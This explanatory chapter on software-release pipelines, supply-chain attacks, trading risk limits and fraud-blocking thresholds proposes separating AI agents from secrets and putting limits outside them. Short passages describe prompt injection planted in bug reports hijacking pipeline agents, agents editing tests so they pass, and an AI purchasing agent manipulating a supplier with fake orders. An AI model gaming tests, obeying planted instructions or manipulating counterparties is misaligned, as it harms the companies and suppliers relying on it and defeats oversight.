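| Full release or rollback | The health check's result | Whether every machine runs the chosen version | The release manager | An updated list of machines and versions |

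Tests catch only the faults that somebody thought of. Jonas's test may confirm that the program pays €980 on a €1,000 invoice, but if nobody wrote a test for an expired discount, the program may still deduct the 2% after the discount has expired. A reviewer might notice the gap. If Jonas adds another commit after the approval, the pipeline should cancel it, because the reviewer hasn't seen the new code.

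Companies need a way to override the gates, since an engineer repairing an outage at night may have no colleague awake to review the fix. The override should alert other people and require a review the next day. Otherwise, it soon becomes the normal way to release anything urgent.

The build runs on a fresh machine, which the pipeline deletes afterwards, so that leftovers from another job can't get into the product. The new version then pays a small share of the invoices, say 10 of the night's 200, while the old version pays the rest. The health check compares the two groups, for example by the share of payments that the bank refuses. If the new version exceeds a limit, the pipeline restores the old one without waiting for a person.

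Ten invoices are too few to reveal a rare fault reliably, just as 100 test invoices were too few for an AI agent. If a busy website sent 5% of its million daily requests to a new version, a fault affecting one request in a hundred would occur hundreds of times a day. The payment company has a much smaller sample, so it should include unusual invoices among its ten, such as credit notes and ones with expired discounts.

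Rollback restores the earlier version of a program, but it doesn't recover money the program has already sent. It can also fail if the new version has changed the stored data into a form the old version can't read. Developers avoid this by adding new data fields in one release and removing the old fields only in a later one, when nobody expects to roll back. A full release also needs a final check that every server has the new version. Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after its staff failed to install new code on one of eight servers.

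### Provenance

Provenance is verifiable information on where, from what source and by which process somebody built a piece of software. A common format for it is the in-toto attestation, named after an open framework for securing the steps of software production. For Jonas's release it might contain the following, with plain names where a real attestation has web addresses:

```
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
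  "subject": [{ "name": "pay-invoices-4.2",
                "digest": { "sha256": "9f2c..." } }],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "release-workflow",
      "externalParameters": { "branch": "main" },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        { "uri": "company/payments",
          "digest": { "gitCommit": "41ab..." } }]
    },
    "runDetails": { "builder": { "id": "hosted-builder" } }
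  }
}
```

The subject identifies the finished package by its hash. The predicate lists the build process, the source commit and the platform that did the work. Somebody has to sign the attestation, and a signing key kept in the pipeline for years would be worth stealing. Sigstore, a free signing service for software, avoids long-lived keys:

1. The build job generates a new pair of keys.
2. It sends the public key to Sigstore's certificate authority, together with a signed statement of the job's identity, like those used in workload identity federation.
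3. The authority checks the statement and issues a certificate that links the key to that identity for about ten minutes.
4. The job signs the attestation and deletes the private key.
5. A public log, which accepts new entries but no changes, records the signature. A timestamp shows that the job signed while the certificate was valid.
6. Before installing the package, the company's release program checks all this and compares the repository and build script with the ones it expects.

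Without the comparison in step 6, a stranger's valid signature would be accepted just like the company's. A related weakness affected npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, which is owned by the code-hosting site GitHub. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) reports that npm identified a package's repository by name and ignored the permanent number that GitHub also supplies. A stranger who registered an abandoned name could therefore publish the package with valid provenance. GitHub has since shipped fixes, and nobody knows whether an attacker used the flaw.

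SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for judging how far to trust provenance. SLSA's *Build* track has three levels above zero, each of which includes the requirements of the one below:

| Level | Requirement | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance exists, perhaps unsigned | A release built by mistake from unfinished code | Forged provenance |
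| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | A package that somebody altered after the build, or built at home and uploaded with a stolen password | Tampering during the build |
| 3 | The platform stops runs from influencing one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | One job planting files in another, or a build step forging its own provenance | Malicious code in the approved source or in an outside package |

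The levels are useful only if someone checks the provenance before installation. Even then, code with Jonas's expired-discount error, or a back door he added on purpose, would pass Build Level 3. Version 1.2 of the SLSA specification therefore restored a separate Source track. Source Level 2 covers the change history, Level 3 requires continuous enforcement of the repository's rules, and Level 4 adds review by a second person.

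### Attacks on the pipeline itself

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program for monitoring computer networks. In 2020 attackers, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, altered Orion's code on the company's build system during compilation. The code in the repository did not change, and SolarWinds signed the altered product as its own. Up to 18,000 customers installed it, and the attackers then broke into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies.

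SolarWinds had no check that the finished product matched its source. Level 2 provenance would not have helped, because the tampering came before the signature. Level 3 would have made the attack harder, but an attacker who controls the whole build platform can defeat it. A stronger check is to build the same source on a separate system and compare the hashes. SolarWinds later adopted parallel builds. Some customers avoided further intrusion because their firewalls blocked Orion's outgoing connections.

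An attacker can also compromise a pipeline through the third-party tools it uses. GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service, lets companies use steps written by outsiders. One of these, tj-actions/changed-files, lists the files that a pull request changes. According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-30066*, on 14 and 15 March 2025 an attacker pointed the step's version labels, v1 through v45.0.7, at a malicious commit. Pipelines that requested the step by one of these labels then ran the attacker's code, even though their own repositories had not changed.

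CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party GitHub Action, CVE-2025-30066* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, lists access keys, GitHub and npm tokens and private keys among the exposed secrets. The affected projects had requested the step by a movable label instead of pinning it to the hash of an exact commit. Provenance would have helped little, since the attacker wanted the secrets and didn't need to alter the product to get them. The attacker had to read the secrets in the build logs, as The Hacker News' *GitHub Action Supply Chain Compromise* (2025) explains, and this limited the damage because outsiders can't see a private project's logs.

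The Shai-Hulud worm, which appeared on npm in September 2025, spread from one developer's packages to another's by searching infected machines for credentials and using them to publish infected versions of the victim's own packages. Snyk, a security company, counts more than 500 packages in the September wave and 492 in another that November. Two controls were missing, since many developers published with long-lived tokens and npm ran a package's installation scripts automatically. Central control of the registry limited the spread because GitHub could remove 500 malicious packages and block others that showed signs of infection (Petri's *GitHub Announces New Security Updates to Block NPM Supply Chain Attacks*).

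GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* urged developers to adopt trusted publishing, which uses workload identity federation to replace long-lived publishing tokens. Infosecurity Magazine reported that npm 12, available from July 2026, stopped running installation scripts by default.

TanStack, a group of popular JavaScript projects, was already using trusted publishing when an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 of its packages in six minutes on 11 May 2026. The attacker did not steal an npm token. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) describes how code from a stranger's pull request reached the release job through a shared store of reusable build files. The release job then ran the code and gave it genuine publishing credentials. Other attacks in 2026 affected more repositories, but this one matters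 most because it defeated the method that GitHub had recommended as a defence against the earlier waves.

Snyk describes the malicious packages in this wave as the first from an npm worm to carry valid Level 3 attestations. The signatures were valid, but Level 3 also requires that one run cannot influence another, and in this attack one run did influence another. A label on an attestation is therefore weaker evidence than an audit of the platform and of how a project uses it. TanStack also had no internal alarm. Outsiders found the malicious versions within about 20 minutes, which limited the damage, but TanStack admitted that detection could have taken far longer if the malware had not accidentally broken some tests.

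Even a 20-minute delay was too long to protect Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. According to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the malicious code ran in its pipeline at 19:21, about a minute after the attacker began publishing. Grafana Labs replaced the leaked credentials but missed one. Another attacker used that credential to copy all of the company's repositories and demanded a ransom, which the company refused to pay. Customers' production systems were unaffected, and staff reversed every change the attacker had made. Grafana Labs then began replacing stored credentials with short-lived ones with narrower permissions.

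Waiting a day before installing new versions would have protected Grafana Labs. Such delays are controversial, as the title of InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) indicates. A delay gives others time to find malicious code but also holds back urgent security fixes, so a company needs an exception for those. Signing cannot replace the delay. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* describes a malicious package from September 2026 that had valid provenance because the attacker could change the source itself. The malicious version was the latest for less than 36 minutes.

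OpenSourceMalware's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) traces a March attack on Trivy, a security scanner that many pipelines run, to a single stolen credential that nobody had revoked. By November, replacing credentials was no longer enough. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) reports on a campaign that used 4,837 stolen accounts and took secrets from more than 1,800 repositories. The attacker created new access rights in victims' cloud accounts, which remain even after every stolen secret is replaced. The attacker also forged passing test results and deleted the pipeline's logs, so a company should accept test results only from its own test system and keep a copy of the logs elsewhere.

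### AI agents' changes and human review

AI coding agents encounter pipelines more often than any other classical control, because they produce code, and companies already have checks for code. The pipeline can test, build and roll back an agent's change just as it can a human developer's. A person should separately approve changes to test files and to the pipeline's own scripts. This precaution matters more with an agent, which may edit the tests if its task is to make them pass.

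Review is harder to maintain because people can read only so much code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools, and by the end of the study period it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

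| Measure | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 (2.09 times) |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Part of the doubling came from changes that affected the whole company. When He and colleagues compared developers only with coworkers in the same month, their main estimate of AI's effect fell to 1.46 times. Reviewers had to deal with the full increase, whatever its cause. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. Most of the extra work ended in approvals without comment.

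He et al. consider the merge rate nearly flat, although the share of pull requests that did not merge rose from 9% to 15%. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But the number of these reversals per developer still rose by an estimated 1.4 times, and customers notice the number of faults more than the rate per change. Counting reversals also misses faults that nobody has found yet and code that has become hard to maintain. The company had better conditions for AI tools than most, so He et al. treat its productivity gain as an upper bound.

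*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public AI research and development repositories from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI, and typically 8.1 percentage points fewer of those with such signs. Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, so a few busy contributors may account for it. Among developers who run fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, to below 30%. This suggests that agents worsened an existing habit of skipping human review.

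*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that developers closed most pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI without explicit review. People who did not own the code they were changing submitted 67.5% of these requests. Projects approved such changes faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members, although a careful project would review them more slowly and closely.

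He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for review as well as output, and to decide in advance which changes can go ahead without a person reviewing them. The payment company might let an automated reviewer approve corrections to help texts, but require a person to read any change to the code that calculates amounts. It could also limit how many pull requests its agents have open at once, so that the agents wait for the reviewers. Otherwise the later gates have to handle the extra changes. With three times as many changes, each staged release has to include more of them or run for a shorter time, and either makes a fault harder to trace.

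### Agents inside the pipeline

Some companies also run agents as steps in the pipeline, to review pull requests, repair failing tests or sort bug reports. These agents read text written by strangers, and the machines they run on may hold the company's publishing and cloud credentials. An attacker who plants an instruction in a bug report could therefore do much of what the tj-actions attacker did by altering code.

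GitHub now lets its command-line coding agent authenticate in GitHub Actions with the pipeline's built-in token, so developers no longer have to create and store a personal one. The built-in token expires after the job, but until then an agent hijacked by prompt injection can misuse any permissions the company has given the token.

A safer design runs the agent in a job that can read the code and the bug report but has no secrets and cannot publish. The agent proposes a change, which goes through the usual tests and human review. A second job holds the publishing credential and runs only fixed, approved code. The two jobs must not share a store of build files, or the agent could affect the release the way the stranger's pull request did at TanStack.

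Lists of forbidden commands are a poor substitute for this separation. Rashidi describes research that tested 1,709 such lists from GitHub and found that 69.0% to 98.6% could be bypassed, depending on the kind of bypass. He also cites a flaw in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, that could let a malicious repository leak a user's API keys before the user had confirmed that the repository was trustworthy. Anthropic has fixed the flaw, but a pipeline usually has nobody present to give that confirmation.

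Agents also bring in outside code. Bloom Security, the company that found the npm naming flaw, estimates that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a developer's machine, usually without anyone reviewing the package or its maintainer. Bloom sells security products, and its estimate rests on data from a few dozen organisations. A company can control these installs by making its agents install packages only from an internal copy of the registry, which applies the waiting period and checks provenance whether or not the agent would.

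## Trading algorithms

Trading firms review and test a program before releasing it. They also check every order it then sends, because a faulty algorithm can lose hundreds of millions of dollars before anyone works out what is wrong.

In the United States, the main rule on these checks is Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010 for brokers with direct access to an exchange. The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires a broker to keep the financial checks under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer can't loosen them to trade faster. The EU's counterpart is RTS 6, formally *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). Britain kept RTS 6 when it left the EU.

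### From strategy to exchange

Suppose a firm's strategy decides to buy 100,000 shares of a company at about €50 each. This is the parent order, worth €5 million. Buying everything at once would push up the price, so an execution algorithm splits the parent into 500 child orders of 200 shares and sends them over the day. Each child order passes through the firm's gateway, the last computer before the exchange, which might make these checks:

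1. The price collar refuses an order priced too far from the market. With a collar of 5%, the gateway won't buy above €52.50.
2. The maximum size and value stop any child order above, say, 1,000 shares or €50,000.
3. The duplicate check looks for an order that the algorithm has already sent. Child orders are alike by design, so the check has to compare their reference numbers or count identical orders within a short time.
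4. The running total adds up the child orders and refuses any that would take the purchase above 100,000 shares.
5. The message-rate limit allows perhaps 50 messages a second, including changes and cancellations.
6. The aggregate capital threshold adds the order to the firm's positions and its other open orders, and refuses it if the sum is more than the firm has decided to risk.

The firm needs limits on the parent order too. If someone types 10 million shares instead of 100,000, the algorithm will produce 50,000 child orders that each look normal, and the running total will match the mistaken parent. ESMA (2026) therefore expects firms to check the parent, each child and the running total. RTS 6 also requires a throttle on repeated executions, which disables a strategy after a set number of runs until a designated person re-enables it.

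Once an order has left the gateway, the firm can only try to cancel it. Under RTS 6, a firm's kill switch must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, on any or all exchanges, but it cannot undo completed trades. To cancel only one algorithm's orders, the firm has to know which algorithm sent each order. This is one reason order records include algorithm identifiers.

The last control is the exchange's circuit breaker, which pauses trading when prices move too far too quickly. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index normally halts all share trading for 15 minutes. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to have mechanisms to manage volatility and arrangements to suspend a member's access. A circuit breaker protects the market more than the firm because it reacts only after the price has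 moved and stops everyone's trades in the affected shares.

| Control | Rule 15c3-5 | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Requires price limits | Require one for each instrument |
| Maximum size and value | Requires size limits | Require both |
| Duplicate check | Names duplicate orders | Require a throttle on repeated executions |
| Message-rate limit | Does not name one | Require one |
| Aggregate capital threshold | Requires one for each customer and for the broker | Require market and credit limits |
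| Kill switch | Does not name one | Require one |
| Circuit breaker | Leaves it to other rules | Require exchanges to manage volatility |

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million after a technician missed one of eight servers while installing new code. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how the omission led to the loss.

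The servers ran Knight's order router, which turned parent orders into child orders. The router still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent child orders until a counter showed that the parent order had been filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and didn't retest Power Peg. If used after that change, Power Peg would have kept sending child orders even after the parent order had been filled.

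In July 2012 Knight added code for a new New York Stock Exchange program for retail customers. The code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker in an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. The flag started the new code on seven servers, but on the eighth it still started Power Peg. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation, and nobody noticed the error.

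At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began e-mailing staff an error that read "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

In the 45 minutes after the opening, the router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Staff searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Incoming orders still carried the flag that activated Power Peg in the old code, so Power Peg started on those servers too. Staff could have stopped the trading without knowing the cause by disconnecting the router, but Knight had given them no guidance on when to do that.

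By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and sold short (sold without owning them) about $3.15 billion in 74 others. Several checks might have limited this:

- Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were full, but did not pass this on to the router. Comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have revealed the problem.
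- Knight had a price limit of 9.5% from the market, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the opening for the opening auction. The 212 orders were of this kind.
- The unmatched trades collected in an internal account, the 33 Account, which had a position limit of $2 million. Knight had not linked this limit to any control that could stop orders.

A rough calculation shows how soon the $2 million limit would have taken effect if Knight had linked it. The two positions add up to $6.65 billion, and 45 minutes is 2,700 seconds:

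$6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 s ≈ $2.5 million per second

$2 million ÷ $2.5 million per second ≈ 0.8 s

If the router had traded at an even pace, it would have reached the limit in about one second. This estimate assumes that the account started empty and received all the unwanted trades. It is based on the final net positions, which leave out any shares that Knight bought and resold during the 45 minutes. Some orders would already have been at the exchange when the block took effect, so Knight would have ended up somewhat above $2 million.

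The exact limit mattered much less than the missing link. If linked, even a limit of $1 billion, 500 times the actual $2 million, would have stopped the router in under seven minutes. The limit could therefore have been set higher than $2 million, which might have interrupted legitimate trading because the 33 Account also held positions from other sources.

According to the SEC, Knight's initial review of its controls, before the incident, mainly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked. Knight did not consider in that review what would happen if the router failed. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used leftover test data to generate prices. It fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under Rule 15c3-5.

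### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's London trading firm had many more checks than Knight, and those checks stopped most of a mistaken order. According to the FCA, a trader wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares to offset the risk of a client's trade. The trader entered 58 million as the number of index units instead of the value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion.

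The trader checked the size in a field that normally shows the basket's value. The price feed was down, so the system used a default price of minus one, and the field displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and continued.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA counts 65 of the 711 as hard blocks, which the trader could not override. The trader overrode the rest, all soft blocks, with one click and without reading the list. One soft block applied to baskets above $100 million, but its message did not give the basket's value because of the missing price feed. A final box showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

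The FCA's account makes it possible to follow the basket through Citigroup's systems:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent to CitiSmart, the algorithmic trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected there because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent to the algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
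| Suspended after trading had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

Both regulators put the orders generated in CitiSmart at $196 billion. The FCA adds that CitiSmart rejected seven of these orders and that $189 billion reached the algorithm.

Citigroup sold only $1.4 billion partly because the trader had chosen an algorithm that spreads its sales over the day. This gave the trader about 14 minutes to notice the mistake and cancel the order. An algorithm meant to sell immediately could have done far more damage. Even so, an index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the FCA and PRA fined it about £62 million in total.

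### Hard and soft blocks

Citigroup's hard blocks had a $2 billion limit for each order within the basket, so an order to sell $1.9 billion of a single company's shares could pass. Its New York desk had had a hard block on a basket's total value since 2013, but the London desk had none. The FCA concluded that such a block would have cancelled the whole basket. Eleven days after the incident, Citigroup added a $4 billion block on baskets in London. It had already cut the limit for each order to $250 million.

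The new basket limit is still almost 70 times the $58 million that the trader meant to sell, so a basket 50 times too large could pass it. Hard blocks must allow the largest legitimate trades. Soft blocks cover trades between the ordinary size and that maximum, but they work only if somebody reads the warnings. ESMA recommends that soft blocks require active input, such as re-entering the order's details. Citigroup's trader might have noticed the error if the system had required the basket's value in dollars.

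ESMA also does not count a block as hard if a trader or the desk can override it, or if a trader can get around it by splitting the order into smaller ones. If a firm wants to send a blocked order anyway, its risk and compliance staff should be involved in changing the limit.

Even a correct block can lead to a loss if staff then complete only part of a linked action. The PRA describes a 2018 incident in which Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price to move a client's position from another bank. The exchange refused both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff noticed the refused purchase, split it in two and sent the first part in time for the closing auction, but they did not notice the refused sale until after the auction. Citigroup had bought 2 million shares without selling any, which pushed up the closing price, and it lost $2.7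 million when the price fell back the next morning.

### Prevention and monitoring

Knight and Citigroup both had monitoring teams, but neither team stopped the orders. Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in the 33 Account when the market opened. But the monitoring program, PMON, did not display the account's limit, raised no alarms, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff had to remember the limit to see that the router had exceeded it.

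Citigroup's system generated 284 alerts about large orders within six seconds. The team that normally watched for them was on leave, and the desk covering for it usually monitored clients' trades. Unaware that its own firm was selling, the covering desk called colleagues and checked the news to find out why the market was falling. Another team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, according to the PRA. That team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

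People are too slow to be the main protection against a fast algorithm. At Knight's average pace, five minutes of deliberation would have added about $740 million to its positions. A check in the gateway acts before the order leaves and doesn't depend on staff being available.

Monitoring is still useful for errors that no limit covers. The Citigroup trader found the mistake by looking at the desk's overall risk, which should have been about $1.1 billion in one direction but was $800 million in the other and growing. The independent checks that Davidovič recommends for scheduled jobs also compare the actual result with the expected one. RTS 6 requires monitoring by the trader and by an independent risk function. ESMA adds that the head of a trading desk is not independent of its traders.

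### Regulators' findings in 2025 and 2026

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) covers ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade checks, and many ran them on an internal server that no order could bypass.

Most of the firms kept a complete inventory of their algorithms. Many inventories described what each algorithm was for, who owned it, who could operate it and in which markets. Some did not name the approved operators. Power Peg stayed on Knight's servers for nine years after Knight stopped using it. An owner who had to account for it every year might well have had it removed.

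The firms also introduced algorithms slowly. They sent small pilot trades to the live market and examined the results closely before allowing more. Many repeated the full review before using an old algorithm in a new market. RTS 6 supports this approach by requiring firms to set limits before deployment on the number of instruments and exchanges, the positions, and the price, value and number of orders. Pilot trades can show whether an algorithm works with the real exchange, but not how it behaves in a crash if the market is calm during the pilot, so some firms also ran simulations with data from past periods of market stress.

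The FCA also found weaker practices. At some firms it was unclear who was responsible for the pre-trade checks, and firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the suppliers' simulations. The FCA mostly reports what "some" or "most" firms did, and it started from the firms' self-assessments, so the review is more useful as a collection of good practice than as a measure of how common each fault is.

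Neither RTS 6 nor the law behind it mentions AI specifically, but ESMA's non-binding briefing of February 2026 does. ESMA notes that some firms use neural networks or generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional algorithms then turn into orders, often with no human intervention. It expects firms to take account of such signals when they set their limits, including whether the technology that produces them is non-deterministic.

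This matters because a firm can often work out the largest order a rule-based strategy will send from its rules. If the signal comes from a neural network, the firm may have to base its order limit on the loss it can afford instead. ESMA also concludes that algorithms should be explainable, because RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have a general understanding of how they operate. That is hard to achieve with a large neural network, but a limit at the gateway works without it.

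The small recalibrations that ESMA warns about can add up to a large untested change within months. Suppose a firm retests an algorithm only if a change alters its average order size by at least 5%, and each weekly recalibration increases that size by 2%. After 35 weeks the average order has doubled (1.02^35 ≈ 2), but no recalibration has triggered a test. If the firm compares each new version with the last one it tested, rather than with the previous week's, the third recalibration triggers a test because the total change is then 6.1%.

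The same comparison makes sense for an AI agent, whose instructions, tools and model may each change in ways that seem minor. ESMA lists replacing an outside supplier or data feed among the changes that should make a firm consider retesting.

### Using trading limits on AI agents

Trading limits are among the easiest controls to transfer to AI agents because they check the order and not the reasoning behind it. Knight's router had a programming fault and Citigroup's trader made a typing error, but the same kind of limit on total value could have stopped both. It would also stop an agent that had misread a document or followed a planted instruction. For the company's payment agent, the checks could look like this:

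| Trading control | Equivalent for the payment agent |
|---|---|
| Price collar | The amount must match the approved invoice |
| Maximum value | No payment above €20,000 |
| Duplicate check | The payment tool's transaction key |
| Running total | Payments on an invoice cannot exceed its amount |
| Message-rate limit | No more than five payments a minute |
| Aggregate capital threshold | No more than €300,000 a night for all agents together |
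| Kill switch | The bank cancels pending payments and refuses new ones |

Like decisions about permissions, these checks belong outside the agent, and every payment has to go through them. Some limits have to apply to the agents' combined payments. If ten agents each have a nightly limit of €300,000, the company is risking €3 million a night.

Soft blocks transfer less well to AI agents. An agent can dismiss a warning as easily as the Citigroup trader did, and if the system asks it to enter the amount again, it may just repeat its mistake. The warning should go to a person, and the company has to keep warnings rare enough for that person to read them. The kill switch also needs planning, because it may stop an agent halfway through a task, such as after paying for goods but before sending the delivery address, much as Citigroup ended up in 2018 with a purchase but no matching sale.

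Many of an agent's actions have no price or quantity. A company can limit how many e-mails an agent sends in an hour, but it can't set a maximum value for an e-mail that reveals a trade secret.

These limits also don't catch harmful conduct made up of orders that are each permissible. In spoofing, a trader who wants to sell at a high price first places large buy orders slightly below the market price. Other traders mistake these for real demand and raise their bids. The spoofer sells to them and cancels the buy orders. Every order can satisfy the price collar, the size limit and the capital threshold, and honest traders also cancel orders all day as prices change. Spoofing is illegal because the trader never intended to buy.

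RTS 6 therefore requires firms to monitor all their trading for signs of manipulation, using software that raises alerts by the following day. This is a detective control, and people must investigate the alerts. The FCA found that at some firms a few staff were responsible for reviewing a large number of alerts. Some firms also gave more thought to misconduct during surveillance than during testing, although the FCA expects them to consider it at both stages.

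An AI system that learns from its profits might learn something like spoofing without anyone suggesting it, and investigators would have no trader to ask about intent. Agents outside finance could do something similar. A purchasing agent told to reduce costs might repeatedly place large orders with a small supplier and cancel them just before the deadline, until the supplier lowers its prices to keep the business. Each order and cancellation would be within the agent's limits, so a gateway that checks one order at a time would miss the pattern. Somebody who read a month of the agent's correspondence with the supplier would probably recognise it.

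## Fraud blocking

A bank that blocks a legitimate payment largely harms a customer, who had no say in the bank's limits and may not know that a program made the decision. Fraud blocking therefore needs some controls, such as notice, appeal and compensation, that a trading desk can do without, because a trading firm that blocks a good order mostly harms itself.

### A card payment from request to answer

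Suppose Maria Keller uses her own card to buy shoes for €95 from an online shop abroad:

1. The shop sends a payment request through its bank and the card network to the bank that issued Maria's card.
2. Her bank checks that the card is valid and that she has enough money.
3. The bank's fraud system works out the features of the payment, such as the amount, the shop's country, the number of payments she has made in the past hour, and how the amount compares with her usual spending.
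4. The system's model puts the probability of fraud at 3%, and its rules turn this score into an action.
5. The bank sends its answer back to the shop.

Maria is waiting at the checkout, so all this can take no more than a second or two. The bank can allow the payment, decline it, or challenge her by asking her to confirm it in her banking app. It can also hold a payment until an employee has reviewed it, but this suits bank transfers better than purchases at a till.

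The shop's country is a useful feature for detecting fraud. According to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the EU's banking regulator (EBA) and central bank (ECB), the card fraud rate is about 17 times higher for payments to recipients outside the European Economic Area (EEA) than for domestic ones. But it also makes every customer on a distant holiday look suspicious.

### Where to set the threshold

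Let *p* be the probability of fraud, *L* the loss if the bank allows a fraudulent payment, and *C* the cost of blocking a good one. Allowing the payment has an expected cost of *pL*, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. Blocking is cheaper when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*

*p*(*C* + *L*) > *C*

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*)

If a wrongly blocked payment costs €5 in lost fees and calls to the help desk, the threshold for Maria's €95 purchase is 5/(5 + 95), or 5%. Her score of 3% is below it, so the bank allows the payment. For a €20 purchase the threshold would be 20%, so a single threshold for all amounts makes little sense.

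Suppose a challenge costs €0.50 in annoyance and abandoned purchases, stops 90% of fraud, and never stops a genuine customer. Its expected cost for the €95 purchase is then €0.50 + 0.1 × €95 × *p*. This makes it cheaper than allowing the payment if *p* is above about 0.6%, and cheaper than declining it if *p* is below about 31%. The bank should therefore challenge Maria. With a challenge available, it should decline only payments with a score above about 31%, instead of all those above 5%.

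Challenges work less well when a fraudster persuades the customer to make the payment, because the customer will confirm it. The EBA (2025) warns that such manipulation is increasing.

The threshold also depends on whose costs the bank counts. Suppose a bank could prevent a possible €500 loss by freezing an account that holds someone's only income. A wrong freeze might cost the bank €5 and the customer €2,000 in missed rent and late fees. The bank will freeze the account at a fraud probability of 1% if it counts only its own cost, but at 80% if it also counts the customer's. A more accurate model would not correct this, because the fault is in *C*. Banks don't bear all of *L* either. The EBA and ECB found that customers bore 38% of card fraud losses in 2024, with shares ranging from 12% in some countries to more than 87% in others.

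### Why most blocks can be wrong

Suppose 0.1% of a million payments are fraudulent, and the system blocks 90% of the fraudulent payments and 1% of the good ones. It blocks 900 of the 1,000 fraudulent payments and 9,990 of the 999,000 good ones. Only about 8% of its 10,890 blocks are correct, because good payments are far more common.

Official figures for cards are lower than this invented 0.1%. In the EBA and ECB data, fraud made up between 0.014% and 0.016% of card payments by number in each half-year from 2022 to 2024. With a rate of 0.015%, the same system would do much worse:

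| Per million payments | Invented rate (0.1%) | EEA rate (about 0.015%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments | 1,000 | 150 |
| Correct blocks | 900 | 135 |
| Wrong blocks | 9,990 | about 9,999 |
| Share of blocks that are right | 8.3% | 1.3% |

The comparison makes the system look slightly worse than it is, because the official figures leave out fraud that banks stopped before any money moved, so the share of attempted fraud must be higher. By value, the card fraud rate in 2024 was 0.033%, about twice the rate by number of payments, so the average fraudulent payment was about twice the size of an ordinary one.

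A bank can still gain from a fraud-blocking system when most of its blocks are wrong. If each fraud costs €95 and each wrong block costs €5, the system in the first column prevents €85,500 of fraud at a cost of €49,950 in wrong blocks. The system in the second column prevents only €12,825 of fraud for about the same cost, so the bank would have to reduce the number of wrong blocks. For half of the blocks to be right at that rate of fraud, the system could block only about one good payment in 7,400.

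### Validation and the end of SR 11-7

The threshold formula works only if a score of 5% really means a 5% chance of fraud. It often doesn't, because fraud is so rare that developers train models on all the fraudulent payments but only a fraction β of the good ones. This inflates the raw score *s*, and the bank has to correct it:

*p* = β*s* / (β*s* + 1 − *s*)

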